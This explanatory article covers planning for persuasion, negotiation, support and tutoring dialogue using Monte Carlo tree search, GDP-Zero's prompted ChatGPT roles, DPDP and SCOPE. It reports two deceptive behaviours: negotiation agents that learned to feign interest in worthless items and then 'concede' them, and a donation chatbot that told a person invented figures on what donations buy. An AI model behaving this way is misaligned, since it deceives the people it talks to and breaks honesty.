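# Planning persuasive and negotiating dialogue with Monte Carlo tree search and simulated users

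## What is dialogue planning, and how does tree search do it?

Dialogue planning is the part of a conversational system that decides what kind of thing to say next, before the system writes any words. It matters most in goal-oriented dialogue, where the system tries to bring about an outcome such as a donation, a deal or relief from distress. Some planners simulate how the conversation might continue after each possible move, score the results, and choose the move that led to the best ones. They often organise these simulations with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. During the search, a simulated user stands in for the other person, and since 2023 researchers have been able to create one by prompting a large language model.

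Suppose a chatbot raising money for the charity Save the Children says hello and then, at its second turn, asks for a donation. The person has never heard of the charity, has no reason yet to give, and says no. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) includes real exchanges with such a chatbot, from a trial with paid online workers. In one, the chatbot asked at its fourth turn, just after the person said they preferred charities that work in the United States, and the person declined. In another, the chatbot used its first six turns for a greeting, questions about past giving, the charity's record and an emotional appeal. It asked at the seventh, and the person agreed to a small donation.

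Those two chats were with different people, so on their own they don't prove anything about timing. In a third chat, a request at turn four succeeded with someone who already knew the charity well. The right moment to ask depends on the person and on what has been said so far, which is a reason to work it out afresh each time.

A system that judges only its next reply will tend to get this wrong. If it scores replies by their immediate chance of producing a donation, it will always ask for one, because no other move can produce one immediately. A question about past giving helps only by making a later request easier to accept. Scoring replies by how likely a human would be to write them causes a different problem, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found in negotiation in *Deal or No Deal?*. There are fewer ways to word an acceptance than a counter-offer, so a model that imitates people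 will often give "deal" a higher probability than any particular counter-offer, even when holding out would earn more.

### A conversation as a decision process

These planners choose among dialogue acts, which are labelled types of move such as "emotion appeal" or "ask for a donation". A separate step turns the chosen act into a sentence, so the planner chooses from a short list of acts rather than every possible utterance.

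Researchers usually write the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices when chance affects the results. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, the state is the whole history so far:

$$s_t = (a_0, u_1^{\text{sys}}, u_1^{\text{usr}}, \dots, a_{t-1}, u_t^{\text{sys}}, u_t^{\text{usr}})$$

Here each $a$ is a dialogue act, each $u^{\text{sys}}$ is the system's wording of it, and each $u^{\text{usr}}$ is the other person's reply. The action is the next dialogue act. The transition is whatever happens after it, chiefly the reply, and this is where chance comes in. The reward $r$ reflects the outcome. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an act given a history, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Over a conversation of at most $T$ turns, the expected total for a policy $\pi$ is

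$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of reward can change what the planner does. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores the conversation when it ends and subtracts a small amount, such as 0.1, for every turn before that. Suppose that a donation is worth 1, that asking now would succeed 30% of the time, and that two turns of groundwork would raise the chance to 60%. Ignoring the discount, asking now is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the planner waits. If the designer doubles the penalty per turn, waiting is worth only 0.2, so the planner asks at once, even though nothing about the person has changed.

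The review *Conversational Agents* (2022) points out that a Markov decision process assumes the system can observe the state, but nobody can know a user's goal for certain. Two users with identical dialogue histories may answer the same request differently because they want different things. The formulation above treats this uncertainty as randomness in the transition. Some planners instead keep a running estimate of what the user wants.

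### The four steps of the search

Even a short list of dialogue acts produces too many conversations to check them all. Seven acts over ten turns make about 282 million sequences, before counting the different possible replies. MCTS therefore samples some of the conversations. It grows a tree in which each node is a point in the conversation and each branch is a move, and it repeats a four-step cycle, spending more of its simulations on moves that have done well.

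Selection comes first. Starting from the current point in the real conversation, the planner walks down the tree, at each node taking the act with the highest value of a formula such as

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average score so far of simulations that took act $a$ at that point, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ counts the times the planner tried $a$ there. The first term favours acts that have scored well, the second favours acts the planner has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

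Suppose that after 20 simulations, "ask for a donation" has an average of 0.40 over 12 tries, "logical appeal" 0.45 over 6, and "ask about past giving" 0.30 over 2. With $c = 0.5$, the three acts score about 0.65, 0.80 and 0.91. The planner therefore tries "ask about past giving" next, even though it has the lowest average, because two tries are too few to rule it out.

When the walk reaches the end of a branch, expansion adds a new node with branches for the acts that could follow. Many planners also use a prior policy here, which gives a first estimate of how likely each act is to be the right one, so that the search spends less time on unpromising acts.

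The third step, evaluation, scores the new position. The classic method is a rollout, which continues the simulated conversation to its end and scores the outcome. (Descriptions that rely on rollouts often call the evaluation step "simulation".) The alternative is to use a model, called an evaluator, to score the unfinished conversation directly. This saves time but makes the search depend on how accurate the evaluator's scores are.

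The last step is backpropagation. The planner goes back up the path it took, adding one to each visit count and $(v - Q)/N$ to each average $Q$, where $v$ is the score and $N$ is the new count. If the simulation above ended in a donation worth 1, the average for "ask about past giving" would rise from 0.30 to 0.53 on its third try, and the next cycle would use the updated values.

After a fixed number of cycles, the system uses the dialogue act with the highest average value or, in some versions, the most visits. The real person answers, and the search starts again from that answer. Replanning every turn limits the damage from a single wrong prediction of what the person will say, but it helps much less when the simulated user repeats the same error every time.

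### What Go supplies and a conversation does not

Tree search works well in Go, where the rules determine the exact board that follows from any move. A dialogue planner has to guess how the user will reply, and each guess builds on earlier ones. Yu and colleagues point out that one slightly improbable reply, once stored in the tree, can distort everything below it.

A Go program can also list its opponent's legal moves and assume that the opponent is trying to win, whereas a person in a conversation can reply with anything. Lewis and colleagues judged that their negotiations branched more widely than Go, even though these were chats about dividing books, hats and balls, in messages that averaged under eight words. The planner also can't assume that the other side's interests are the opposite of its own. Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language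 based Persuasion Games*, describe a travel website that profits from any booking and a customer who cares whether the hotel is good. Their interests are neither the same nor opposite, so the planner can't predict what the customer will do by assuming the strongest opposing move.

The results of some dialogues are also hard to score. A game of Go ends with a winner and a sale ends with a price, but Deng and colleagues note that success in tutoring or counselling is a matter of judgement: how much the student learned, or how far the distress eased. A search requires thousands of these judgements. A Go program can also practise against itself for the cost of electricity, while experience with real users is far more expensive to gather, as *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (2018) observes.

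### The four standard tasks

Four datasets recur in this research. PersuasionForGood has 300 labelled conversations in which one person urges another to donate to Save the Children. Its labels cover ten persuasive strategies and seven other moves. Some of these don't suit a chatbot, which, for example, has no personal story to tell. In CraigslistBargain, a buyer and a seller, each with a target price, haggle over an item. Deng and colleagues plan with 11 bargaining strategies for this dataset. ESConv has 1,300 emotional support cases, each describing a person's problem, and eight support strategies. CIMA consists of role-played lessons in which a teacher uses five teaching strategies to help a student translate an English phrase into Italian.

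ESConv and CIMA are collaborative, with the system helping a person who wants to feel better or to learn. In CraigslistBargain, the parties' interests conflict because every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller, though both may prefer some deal to none. PersuasionForGood doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the person has nothing against the charity but may have good reasons to keep their money. Success therefore means different things across the four tasks. A planner that does well on CIMA has given users something they wanted, which may or may not be true of one that does well on PersuasionForGood.

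### Planners before large language models

Searching ahead in conversation is older than ChatGPT. Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls, after each person was privately told what the items were worth to them. They trained a network to imitate these negotiators. Their planner then drafted ten candidate messages, used the same network to play out five complete continuations, or rollouts, of each, and sent the message with the best average score. Every candidate got five rollouts even if its first few scored badly, so this was not yet a tree search.

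Planning still raised the average score against the imitating network from 5.4 to 7.3 out of 10. It helped less against people, raising the score from 4.7 to 5.2. The team also trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good deals. With planning added, this system scored 8.3 against the imitating network but only 4.6 against people, no better than plain imitation, because 43% of its negotiations with people ended without an agreement. It tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The simulated partner was likely to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Without being programmed to, the systems would also feign interest in an item worth nothing to them and later "concede" it.

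A weakness of those rollouts was that they fixed the other side's goal arbitrarily. Jang, Lee and Kim (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning and Learning for Goal-Oriented Dialogues*, used the same negotiation data but made the hidden goal $g$ something to infer from the history $h_t$:

$$P(g \mid h_t) \propto P(g)\, p(h_t \mid g)$$

Their planner starts by treating all 1,331 combinations of item values as equally likely, then gives more weight to those that best explain what the opponent has said. Each simulation draws one combination from this distribution as the opponent's goal and keeps it to the end. Against the imitating network, simple rollouts scored 6.88, ordinary MCTS 8.14, and MCTS with inferred goals 8.54. Most of the improvement came from the tree search, and a smaller part came from inferring the opponent's goals. But these scores are against a simulated partner, and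 the earlier experiment showed that such scores can carry over poorly to people.

In *Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Monte Carlo Tree Search with Dueling Network* (2020), Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied MCTS to a more cooperative task, booking cinema tickets. They simulated the customer with hand-written rules and trained a network to predict the simulated customer's responses. The search used these predictions to run 50 simulations per turn. After 300 training episodes, the agent completed 93% of bookings, compared with 86% for the same agent without search.

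*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) reports the most direct test on people. Its system argued with British participants about university tuition fees using 146 prepared arguments, and the participants picked their counterarguments from a menu. Before each move, the system ran 1,000 MCTS simulations using a model of which arguments the person probably believed and which concerns, such as student debt or fairness, mattered to them. A baseline system chose its counterarguments at random.

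Participants' beliefs shifted by an average of 0.162 after the planned dialogues and 0.139 after the random ones, on a scale from −3 to 3. Only the first shift was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two systems differed significantly, and the gap of 0.023 is tiny on this scale. In the dialogues where the system countered every point the participant raised, the random baseline had the larger average shift. Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest.

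Each of these planners needed data about people in the specific situation it planned for. For the tuition-fee system, 80 people rated each of 13 batches of arguments, at least 40 more per batch tagged the concerns involved, and another 110 ranked those concerns. Raifer and colleagues built a planner that chose which of seven hotel reviews to show a customer, and they trained its customer model on records from a 509-game experiment with human players. A new topic required new data. Even existing labels could be unreliable. When Yu and colleagues trained or prompted models to predict the next dialogue act in PersuasionForGood, the best accuracy was 25%, partly because different persuaders do different things at the same point in a conversation. Errors that a simulator learns from noisy labels also affect the search.

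Prompted language models removed most of that work. GDP-Zero, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, involves no training. Its only task-specific inputs for charity appeals are a few lines of background, a list of seven acts and one sample conversation.

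## How can one language model play planner, user and evaluator?

At each step of its search, GDP-Zero needs four things: a guess at which dialogue act should come next, a sentence that carries out the act, the other person's reply, and a score for the conversation so far. Earlier planners used trained networks or hand-written rules for these jobs. Yu and colleagues give all four to one language model, the April 2023 version of ChatGPT, and change only the prompt.

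All four prompts use the same sample conversation. A persuader asks whether the other person has heard of Save the Children, describes its work, and makes an emotional appeal when the person worries that donations end up with well-paid executives. The persuader then asks for money, and the person agrees to give a dollar. From prompt to prompt, the differences lie mainly in whose part ChatGPT takes and which lines start with a label. The team's released code, *GDP-Zero*, fills in settings that the paper leaves out:

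| Job | What ChatGPT writes | Samples per request | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | A label for the persuader's next act | 15 | 1.0 |
| Persuader | A line that carries out a given act | 1 | 0.7 |
| Simulated user | A reaction label and a reply | 1 | 1.1 |
| Evaluator | A reaction label in answer to a donation request | 10 | 1.1 |

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Near 0, the model almost always writes the most likely continuation. At 1.1, the same prompt can produce quite different replies, and the simulated user needs that variety because real people differ.

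### The four prompts

For the prior policy, the prompt tells ChatGPT that it is the persuader and lists seven acts: logical appeal, emotion appeal, credibility appeal, a question about the charity, a donation request, a greeting, and "other" for anything else. In the sample conversation, each of the persuader's lines starts with the name of its act in square brackets, so ChatGPT's continuation of the real conversation usually starts with one as well. GDP-Zero samples 15 continuations, cuts each off after a few words, and counts the labels. It then adds one to every count, a correction known as add-one smoothing, and divides by the total:

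$$P(s,a) = \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{15 + 7}$$

Suppose that ChatGPT proposes a logical appeal 8 times, an emotion appeal 4 times, a donation request twice and a credibility appeal once. Their priors are 9/22, 5/22, 3/22 and 2/22, or about 0.41, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.09. The three acts that ChatGPT never proposed get 1/22 each, about 0.05. Without the added one they would get zero, and the search would have almost no reason to try them. (The probabilities in the paper's own example add up to only 0.71. Under this rule they should add up to 1.)

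GDP-Zero turns the chosen act into an instruction in plain English. For a donation request, the instruction is that the persuader asks whether the other person would like to make a small donation. GDP-Zero places this instruction directly after the person's last message, and ChatGPT then writes the persuader's line.

ChatGPT doesn't always follow the instruction. In one conversation from the trial with online workers, the planner chose a logical appeal, but ChatGPT described the charity's food, health and education work and then asked whether the person would be "interested in supporting this charity". When this happens during the search, the estimated value of the logical appeal partly reflects the effect of a donation request. Yu and colleagues list such mismatches among the method's limitations.

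The prompt for the simulated user swaps the persuader's and potential donor's roles. A chat model's input marks each message as coming from the model or from its user. GDP-Zero now marks the persuader's lines as the user's and the potential donor's lines as the model's. It tells ChatGPT that someone is trying to persuade it to donate and that it may or may not want to. Each reply must start with one of five labels: "no donation", "negative reaction", "neutral", "positive reaction" or "donate". In the paper's example, the persuader says that the charity works in over 100 countries, and the simulated user answers with a positive reaction: "That sounds really good! How can I get involved?"

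With these labels, the program can detect a donation without interpreting free text. It treats a reply with a missing or unknown label as neutral. Real people don't label their messages, so during a live chat GDP-Zero prompts ChatGPT five times to label the latest message and uses the most common answer.

The evaluator takes the potential donor's part as well. GDP-Zero adds one more line from the persuader to the simulated conversation, asking whether the person would be interested in donating to Save the Children. It then samples ten answers, reads only their labels, and averages these values:

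| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Donate | 1 |
| Positive reaction | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Negative reaction | −0.5 |
| No donation | −1 |

If two answers are "donate", three are positive, four are neutral and one is negative, the score is

$$v = \frac{2(1) + 3(0.5) + 4(0) + 1(-0.5)}{10} = 0.30$$

Yu and colleagues describe this score as the probability of success, but it can be negative, so it is better read as an average reaction. With answers as mixed as these, the average of ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15, so a difference of 0.1 between two acts may be due to chance.

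The evaluator measures how willing the simulated person would be to donate if asked at that moment, rather than continuing the conversation to its end as a classic rollout would. The search therefore credits a question or appeal that prepares for a later request only if it would make an immediate request more likely to succeed, or if the search goes on to simulate the turns in which it helps.

The evaluator's prompt in the paper includes the reminder that the person may not want to donate, but the prompt in the *GDP-Zero* code leaves it out, a small difference that may affect these scores. Both versions show ChatGPT a single example of how a potential donor behaves, in which the donor agrees to donate.

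Using one model for every role saves building separate ones, but no role provides an independent check on the others. Suppose ChatGPT overestimates how much statistics move people. It will then propose logical appeals often, write simulated users who respond well to them, and give the resulting conversations high scores. Running more simulations averages out the randomness in the replies, but it can't correct a mistake that all four roles share.

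### Choosing an act to simulate

GDP-Zero chooses which act to try next with a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence tree bound". Like the selection formula in the previous section, it adds a bonus for rarely tried acts to the average score. The difference is that the bonus also depends on the prior:

$$\text{PUCT}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

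$Q$, $N$ and $c$ mean the same as before, and GDP-Zero sets $c$ to 1. The sum under the square root is the total number of times that acts have been tried at that node.

The formula printed in the paper omits the prior, $P(s,a)$, apparently by mistake. The paper's pseudocode stores a prior at each new node, but the search would never use it under the printed formula. The *GDP-Zero* code multiplies the bonus by the prior, as does the AlphaGo formula given in the documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library.

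The selection step below uses the priors from the example above and assumes that the search has made four tries from the current point in the conversation. The scores are made up, and untried acts start with an average of 0.

| Act | Prior $P$ | Tries $N$ | Average $Q$ | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 0.41 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Emotion appeal | 0.23 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Donation request | 0.14 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
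| Credibility appeal | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Question about the charity | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Greeting | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

There have been four tries, and the square root of 4 is 2, so the logical appeal scores 0.10 + 0.41 × 2/3, or about 0.37. The emotion appeal scores 0.30 + 0.23 × 2/2, or about 0.53, so the search picks it.

The printed formula omits the prior and would lead to a different choice. Each of the four untried acts would score 2.0, compared with 1.30 for the emotion appeal, so the next simulation would go to one of them. One of the four is a greeting, and trying it in the middle of a conversation would waste one of only ten simulations per turn. The prior steers the planner towards acts that are plausible according to ChatGPT.

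The starting average for untried acts, written $Q_0$, also controls exploration. Yu and colleagues tested values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and used 0.25 in their trial with people. In the table above, a starting value of 0.25 would raise the credibility appeal from 0.18 to 0.43, ahead of the logical appeal. This boost lasts only until the search tries the act, because the first real score replaces $Q_0$ completely.

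### Simulating a turn and updating the tree

The search has tried the emotion appeal once before, so that act already has a node with its own prior. The search moves to this node, ChatGPT writes the appeal and the simulated user's reply, and the search selects another act. It hasn't tried any act from this node yet, so the code picks the one with the highest prior, which we can suppose is a donation request. ChatGPT writes the request and another reply, which brings the search to a new node. The search then samples 15 act labels to set that node's prior and 10 reactions to score it.

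GDP-Zero then goes back up the path and updates the count and average of each act on it, using the backpropagation rule from the previous section. If the score is 0.50, the donation request after the emotion appeal has one try and an average of 0.50. The emotion appeal goes from one try to two, and its average rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + (0.50 − 0.30)/2 = 0.40. An act can therefore gain credit for what it makes possible a turn later, which is the purpose of looking ahead.

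GDP-Zero doesn't discount the score as it passes up the tree, although Yu and colleagues include a discount factor when they define the problem. It also has no per-turn penalty like the one Deng and colleagues apply. A donation four turns from now therefore counts as much as one on the next turn.

The number of simulations limits how far ahead the planner can look. The first simulation of each turn only evaluates the current position, so a search with ten simulations makes nine passes down the tree. With seven dialogue acts to choose from at each turn, the search can follow at most one or two lines of dialogue many turns ahead.

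The search also treats acceptance and refusal differently. A branch normally ends with a score of 1 when the simulated user donates, but the code lets it continue after a refusal, so the planner can simulate another appeal and another request. The simulated user never leaves the conversation, as real people do. The negotiating system that Lewis and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning lost many of its deals because people walked away.

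### Why the tree stores acts instead of sentences

In an ordinary search tree for dialogue, each node stands for an exact transcript. Researchers call this closed-loop search, and it has trouble with a simulated user whose replies vary. If ChatGPT writes a new reply each time the search tries an emotion appeal, each reply produces a transcript that isn't in the tree yet. The search keeps creating new nodes one turn ahead and never gets deeper. More generally, Sokota, Ho and colleagues point out in *Monte Carlo Tree Search With Iteratively Refining State Abstractions* that MCTS in its original form can shrink to a one-step search when outcomes involve chance.

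The simplest fix is to store the first reply and reuse it on every visit. This lets the tree grow deeper, but everything below that point depends on a single reply. Suppose that nine times out of ten the simulated person responds well to a credibility appeal and the conversation scores 0.40. The other time, ChatGPT writes something unusual, perhaps that the person has just lost their job, and the conversation scores −0.60. The appeal's average is 0.30, but if the tree stores the unusual reply, the search will value the appeal at −0.60 and probably choose something else. More simulations won't help, because they all continue from the same reply.

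GDP-Zero uses open-loop search, in which a node stands for a sequence of acts, such as "credibility appeal, then emotion appeal", whatever the exact words were. Each node has a cache of up to $k$ simulated versions of the conversation so far. When the search passes through a node, it picks one at random and extends it with the next act. If the next node's cache has fewer than $k$ versions, ChatGPT writes a new line and a new reply. Once the cache is full, the search reuses a stored version. The search averages all the scores together, so the estimate for an act reflects several possible reactions.

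In the trial with people, $k$ was 3. With the numbers above, the chance that all three cached replies are unusual is one in a thousand. The chance that exactly one is unusual is 24%, and the average of the three is then about 0.07, well below the correct 0.30. The cache makes a serious error much less likely, but three replies are a small sample, and once the cache is full, further simulations add no new replies at that point in the dialogue.

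The first reply also keeps some influence because the *GDP-Zero* code calculates a node's prior once, from the version of the conversation that first reached it. If that version contains a strange reply, the prior will favour acts that suit that reply, even when later visits use more typical versions.

Open-loop search also can't plan different acts for different replies. Suppose the planner asks about the charity, and half of the simulated users say they admire it while the other half have never heard of it. A donation request would then score 0.80 with the admirers and −0.60 with the others, while an emotion appeal would score 0.30 and 0.20. A planner that waited for the answer would ask the admirers for money and make an emotion appeal to the others, for an average of 0.50. An open-loop tree has one node for both groups, so the search looks for the act with the best average across them,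 which is the emotion appeal at 0.25.

The search would therefore estimate the question at only half its real value. The live chatbot starts a new search every turn, so it chooses its next act after hearing the real answer. But it may never ask the question, because the search that undervalued it may have picked another act. Closed-loop search has separate nodes for the two answers and could find the better plan if it simulated both often enough.

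### Choosing the sentence to send

After the last simulation, GDP-Zero picks the act it tried most often. This is safer than picking the act with the highest average score, because an act tried only a few times can have a high average from one lucky score.

The chatbot then needs a sentence. The search has already written up to $k$ versions of the chosen act, and GDP-Zero keeps a separate average for each one:

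$$v_h \leftarrow \frac{v_h N_h + v}{N_h + 1}$$

Here $v_h$ is the average score of the simulations that used that version, and $N_h$ is the number of those simulations before the update. GDP-Zero sends the person the line with the highest average, a step Yu and colleagues call response selection. If three emotional appeals have averages of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, the chatbot uses the one with 0.45 instead of having ChatGPT write a new one.

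With ten simulations, each of these averages may rest on only one or two scores, so the winning line may have won by luck. The procedure also doesn't check whether a line is true, so a line that impresses the simulated user will score well even if its figures are wrong. In one of the trial's conversations, the chatbot told a person that $50 could give ten families clean water for a month and that $5 could buy malaria medicine for a child. The prompts contained neither figure. The only information about donations in the background text was that small ones, like $1 or $2, "go a long way".

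The search changes which acts the chatbot uses. The comparison chatbot in the trial always picked the most probable act from the same prior and wrote its lines from the same prompt. In turns 3 to 5, it strongly preferred logical appeals, while GDP-Zero divided its choices fairly evenly among appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. GDP-Zero also asked for donations less often in the first five turns and more often in turns 6 to 10. The evaluator may partly explain this timing, because it adds a donation request to every simulated conversation it scores, so the planner can test how a request would go without using a real turn.

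### Removing parts of the method

To find out which parts of GDP-Zero help, Yu and colleagues removed some of them and compared the results, a kind of experiment known as an ablation. They took the first 20 conversations in PersuasionForGood and had each version write the persuader's next line at each turn. ChatGPT then judged whether that line or the human persuader's original was more likely to lead to a donation. Each search used 20 simulations. The team ran the tests with ChatGPT and with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and repeated each one three times. The figures show how often the judge preferred the generated line:

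| Version | With Codex | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Full GDP-Zero | 45.5% | 91.1% |
| Without response selection | 40.8% | 91.0% |
| Closed-loop search | 39.2% | 88.1% |
| No search | 38.1% | 87.2% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop search contributes the most and that response selection adds a further improvement. Switching to closed-loop search causes the largest drop with both models, 6.3 points with Codex and 3.0 with ChatGPT, which is most of the gain over using no search.

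In the code for the closed-loop version, ChatGPT or Codex writes one fixed line and one fixed reply for each act at each point in the conversation. With no alternative lines to choose from, this version lacks response selection as well as open-loop search. Comparing it with the version that lacks only response selection is therefore the fairer test of open-loop search.

On that comparison, open-loop search adds 2.9 points with ChatGPT and 1.6 with Codex. The Codex figure is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 1.5 and 3.4 points for these two versions. Response selection adds 4.7 points with Codex but only 0.1 with ChatGPT. So with Codex, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the best of several drafts, while with ChatGPT it seems to come from averaging over several simulated replies when choosing the act.

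One possible explanation is that Codex's drafts vary more in quality, which leaves more to gain by picking the best one. The experiment can't confirm this because it covered only 20 conversations, and with ChatGPT the human lines lost so often that no version had much room to stand out. The judge was also the model that had scored the drafts during the ChatGPT searches, so it may have favored drafts it had already scored highly.

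The ablations also omit a useful comparison with a system that writes several lines for the most probable act, scores each with the evaluator and sends the best, without building a tree. The Codex results suggest that such a system might recover a good part of the gain with much less computation.

### The cost of one turn

The code makes it possible to count how many requests GDP-Zero sends to ChatGPT before it says anything. The first simulation of a turn needs two, one for the 15 act labels and one for the 10 reactions. Each later simulation needs at least four: one for the persuader's line, one for the simulated reply, and two for the new node's prior and score. Ten simulations therefore take

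$$2 + 9 \times 4 = 38$$

requests if none of them goes deeper than one turn. But with only seven acts to try, at least two of the nine passes have to go a level deeper, and each extra level requires another line and another reply. That brings the total to 42, and labelling the real person's last message makes it 43. The number can be lower when a simulated donation ends a branch early, or higher when the search goes deeper.

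In those 43 requests, ChatGPT produces about 250 act and reaction labels and 22 lines of simulated dialogue. The person sees one of those lines. A chatbot that skips the search and uses the act with the highest prior probability needs two requests.

All of this takes time. Yu and colleagues measured these averages with ChatGPT:

| Simulations $n$ | Cache size $k$ | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 18 seconds |
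| 10 | 1 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 2 | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 3 | 36 seconds |
| 20 | 3 | 75 seconds |
| 50 | 3 | 740 seconds |

A smaller cache saves time because the search reuses stored replies sooner, but it then relies on fewer of them. With 5 to 20 simulations, each takes roughly the same time, a little under four seconds. With 50, each takes almost 15 seconds, for a total of more than 12 minutes. Deeper branches need more requests, but they probably don't explain a fourfold increase. OpenAI limited how many requests a customer could send, and the code waits two to eight seconds before repeating a failed request, so much of the 12 minutes may have been waiting.

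GDP-Zero did best against unplanned ChatGPT with 50 simulations, when the judge preferred it 59% of the time, but that setting was too slow for a live chat. For the trial with people, Yu and colleagues used ten simulations and a cache of three, which still meant a wait of about 35 seconds between messages. They note that such delays may affect how persuasive the chatbot seems. People may also lose interest when each reply takes that long.

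The search is slow partly because PUCT uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one, which makes it harder to run several at the same time. The released code also builds a new tree for every turn and discards the old one, including the simulated conversations that began with the line the chatbot has just sent. Yu and colleagues suggest running parts of the search in parallel and reusing parts of the old tree. Reuse would work best when the real person's answer resembled one of the simulated replies, because the old scores depend on those replies.

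## How have later planners cut the cost of the search?

GDP-Zero sends ChatGPT about 43 requests for every line that the person sees, even on turns where the right move is obvious. Later planners save requests by searching only on difficult turns, simulating the conversation without writing it out, replacing the tree, ruling out most moves in advance, or doing the heaviest computation before the conversation starts.

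### Searching only when unsure

*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner called Dual-Process Dialogue Planning (DPDP). The name comes from a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. DPDP's fast part is a policy model, a version of the language model RoBERTa small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. It reads the conversation and gives each dialogue act a probability. The slow part is a tree search that reuses GDP-Zero's code.

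DPDP decides between them by looking at the gap between the two most probable acts, $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$:

$$\delta = \pi(a_{(1)} \mid s) - \pi(a_{(2)} \mid s)$$

If the gap between the policy model's two highest probabilities is larger than a threshold $\eta$, DPDP uses the most probable act without searching. Otherwise it searches. Suppose that a person in distress has described a problem at work, and the policy model gives "question" a probability of 0.62 and "reflection of feelings" 0.15. The gap is 0.47, so DPDP asks a question. If the probabilities were 0.31 and 0.28, the gap would be 0.03 and DPDP would search.

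The designer chooses what share of turns to search, and DPDP works out the threshold from that share. For a share of 20%, it keeps a list of the gaps so far and sets the threshold at their 20th percentile. The share it actually searches only approximates the target. With a target of 75%, DPDP searched 68% of turns in emotional support, 81% in tutoring and 60% in price negotiation.

A planner with a 20% target will therefore search on about a fifth of its turns even if its policy model is almost always right. A small gap can also mean that two acts are equally good. He and colleagues give the example of someone facing a crisis at work, where a therapist could reasonably offer either advice or sympathy, and a search would use calls on a choice that hardly matters. It is more serious when the policy model is confident and wrong, because the gap is then large and DPDP does not search.

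According to He and colleagues, an act from the policy model takes 3 calls to ChatGPT, and an act from the search takes up to 30. ChatGPT needs one call each to write the system's line, write the simulated user's reply and score the result, and a search with ten simulations can repeat all three ten times. A planner that searches on half its turns would average at most 16.5 calls per turn. These figures come from tests in which ChatGPT played the user. With a real user, who writes their own replies, an act from the policy model would need only one call to write the line, and perhaps another to check whether the conversation had reached its goal.

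DPDP's searches also need fewer calls to ChatGPT than GDP-Zero's because the policy model supplies the prior. In tutoring, this trained prior also made the search much more successful. When DPDP searched at every turn, it succeeded in 97% of cases with the trained prior, 77% when it treated all acts as equally likely, and 75% with a prior from ChatGPT. A possible reason, according to He and colleagues, is that a student's answer often leaves only one suitable next move, which a short search can easily miss. In emotional support, where several moves may be suitable, the choice of prior made little difference.

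### Training the policy on the search's choices

DPDP's policy model needs training, which happens in two stages. The first uses existing conversations between people, with labels for the acts. ChatGPT scores each turn, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \hat{Q}(s_t, a_t)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the discounted total of the scores. An act with a high total becomes more probable, and an act with a negative total becomes less probable. Ordinary imitation would treat every human choice as equally good, including the mistakes.

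In the second stage, ChatGPT plays both the system and the user in practice conversations, and MCTS chooses every act for the system. The policy model learns from these choices and their scores, then gives the search a better prior. With that prior, the search makes better choices, which the policy model learns from in turn. The Go program AlphaZero improves in the same way.

This moves much of the computation from the live chat to training. Practice with a full search on every turn took 5 hours for emotional support, 3 for tutoring and 15.5 for negotiation. He and colleagues cut the number of practice rounds to limit the cost, but still made far more calls to ChatGPT than Deng and colleagues needed to train a policy without search.

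More search didn't always help. In emotional support, the success rate rose from 90% with no search to 99% with a search on every turn. In tutoring, it peaked at 98.2% when DPDP searched half the turns, then fell to 97.3% with more search, a difference of one of the 113 test cases. He and colleagues attribute this decline to "overthinking", but it seems safer to conclude that searching the other half of the turns gained nothing.

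In some settings, more search lowered the total number of calls because the conversations ended sooner. Some of this reduction is probably misleading, since He et al. found that ChatGPT, as the judge, sometimes ended a support conversation by deciding too early that the person's problem was solved.

### Simulating conversations as vectors

When DPDP does search, it still uses ChatGPT to write every simulated exchange. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a planner, SCOPE, that avoids this by simulating conversations as vectors, or lists of numbers. These vectors are embeddings, which means that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. SCOPE takes them from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta released for detecting harmful content. Each conversation becomes a point with 4,096 coordinates,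 and each new message moves it to another point.

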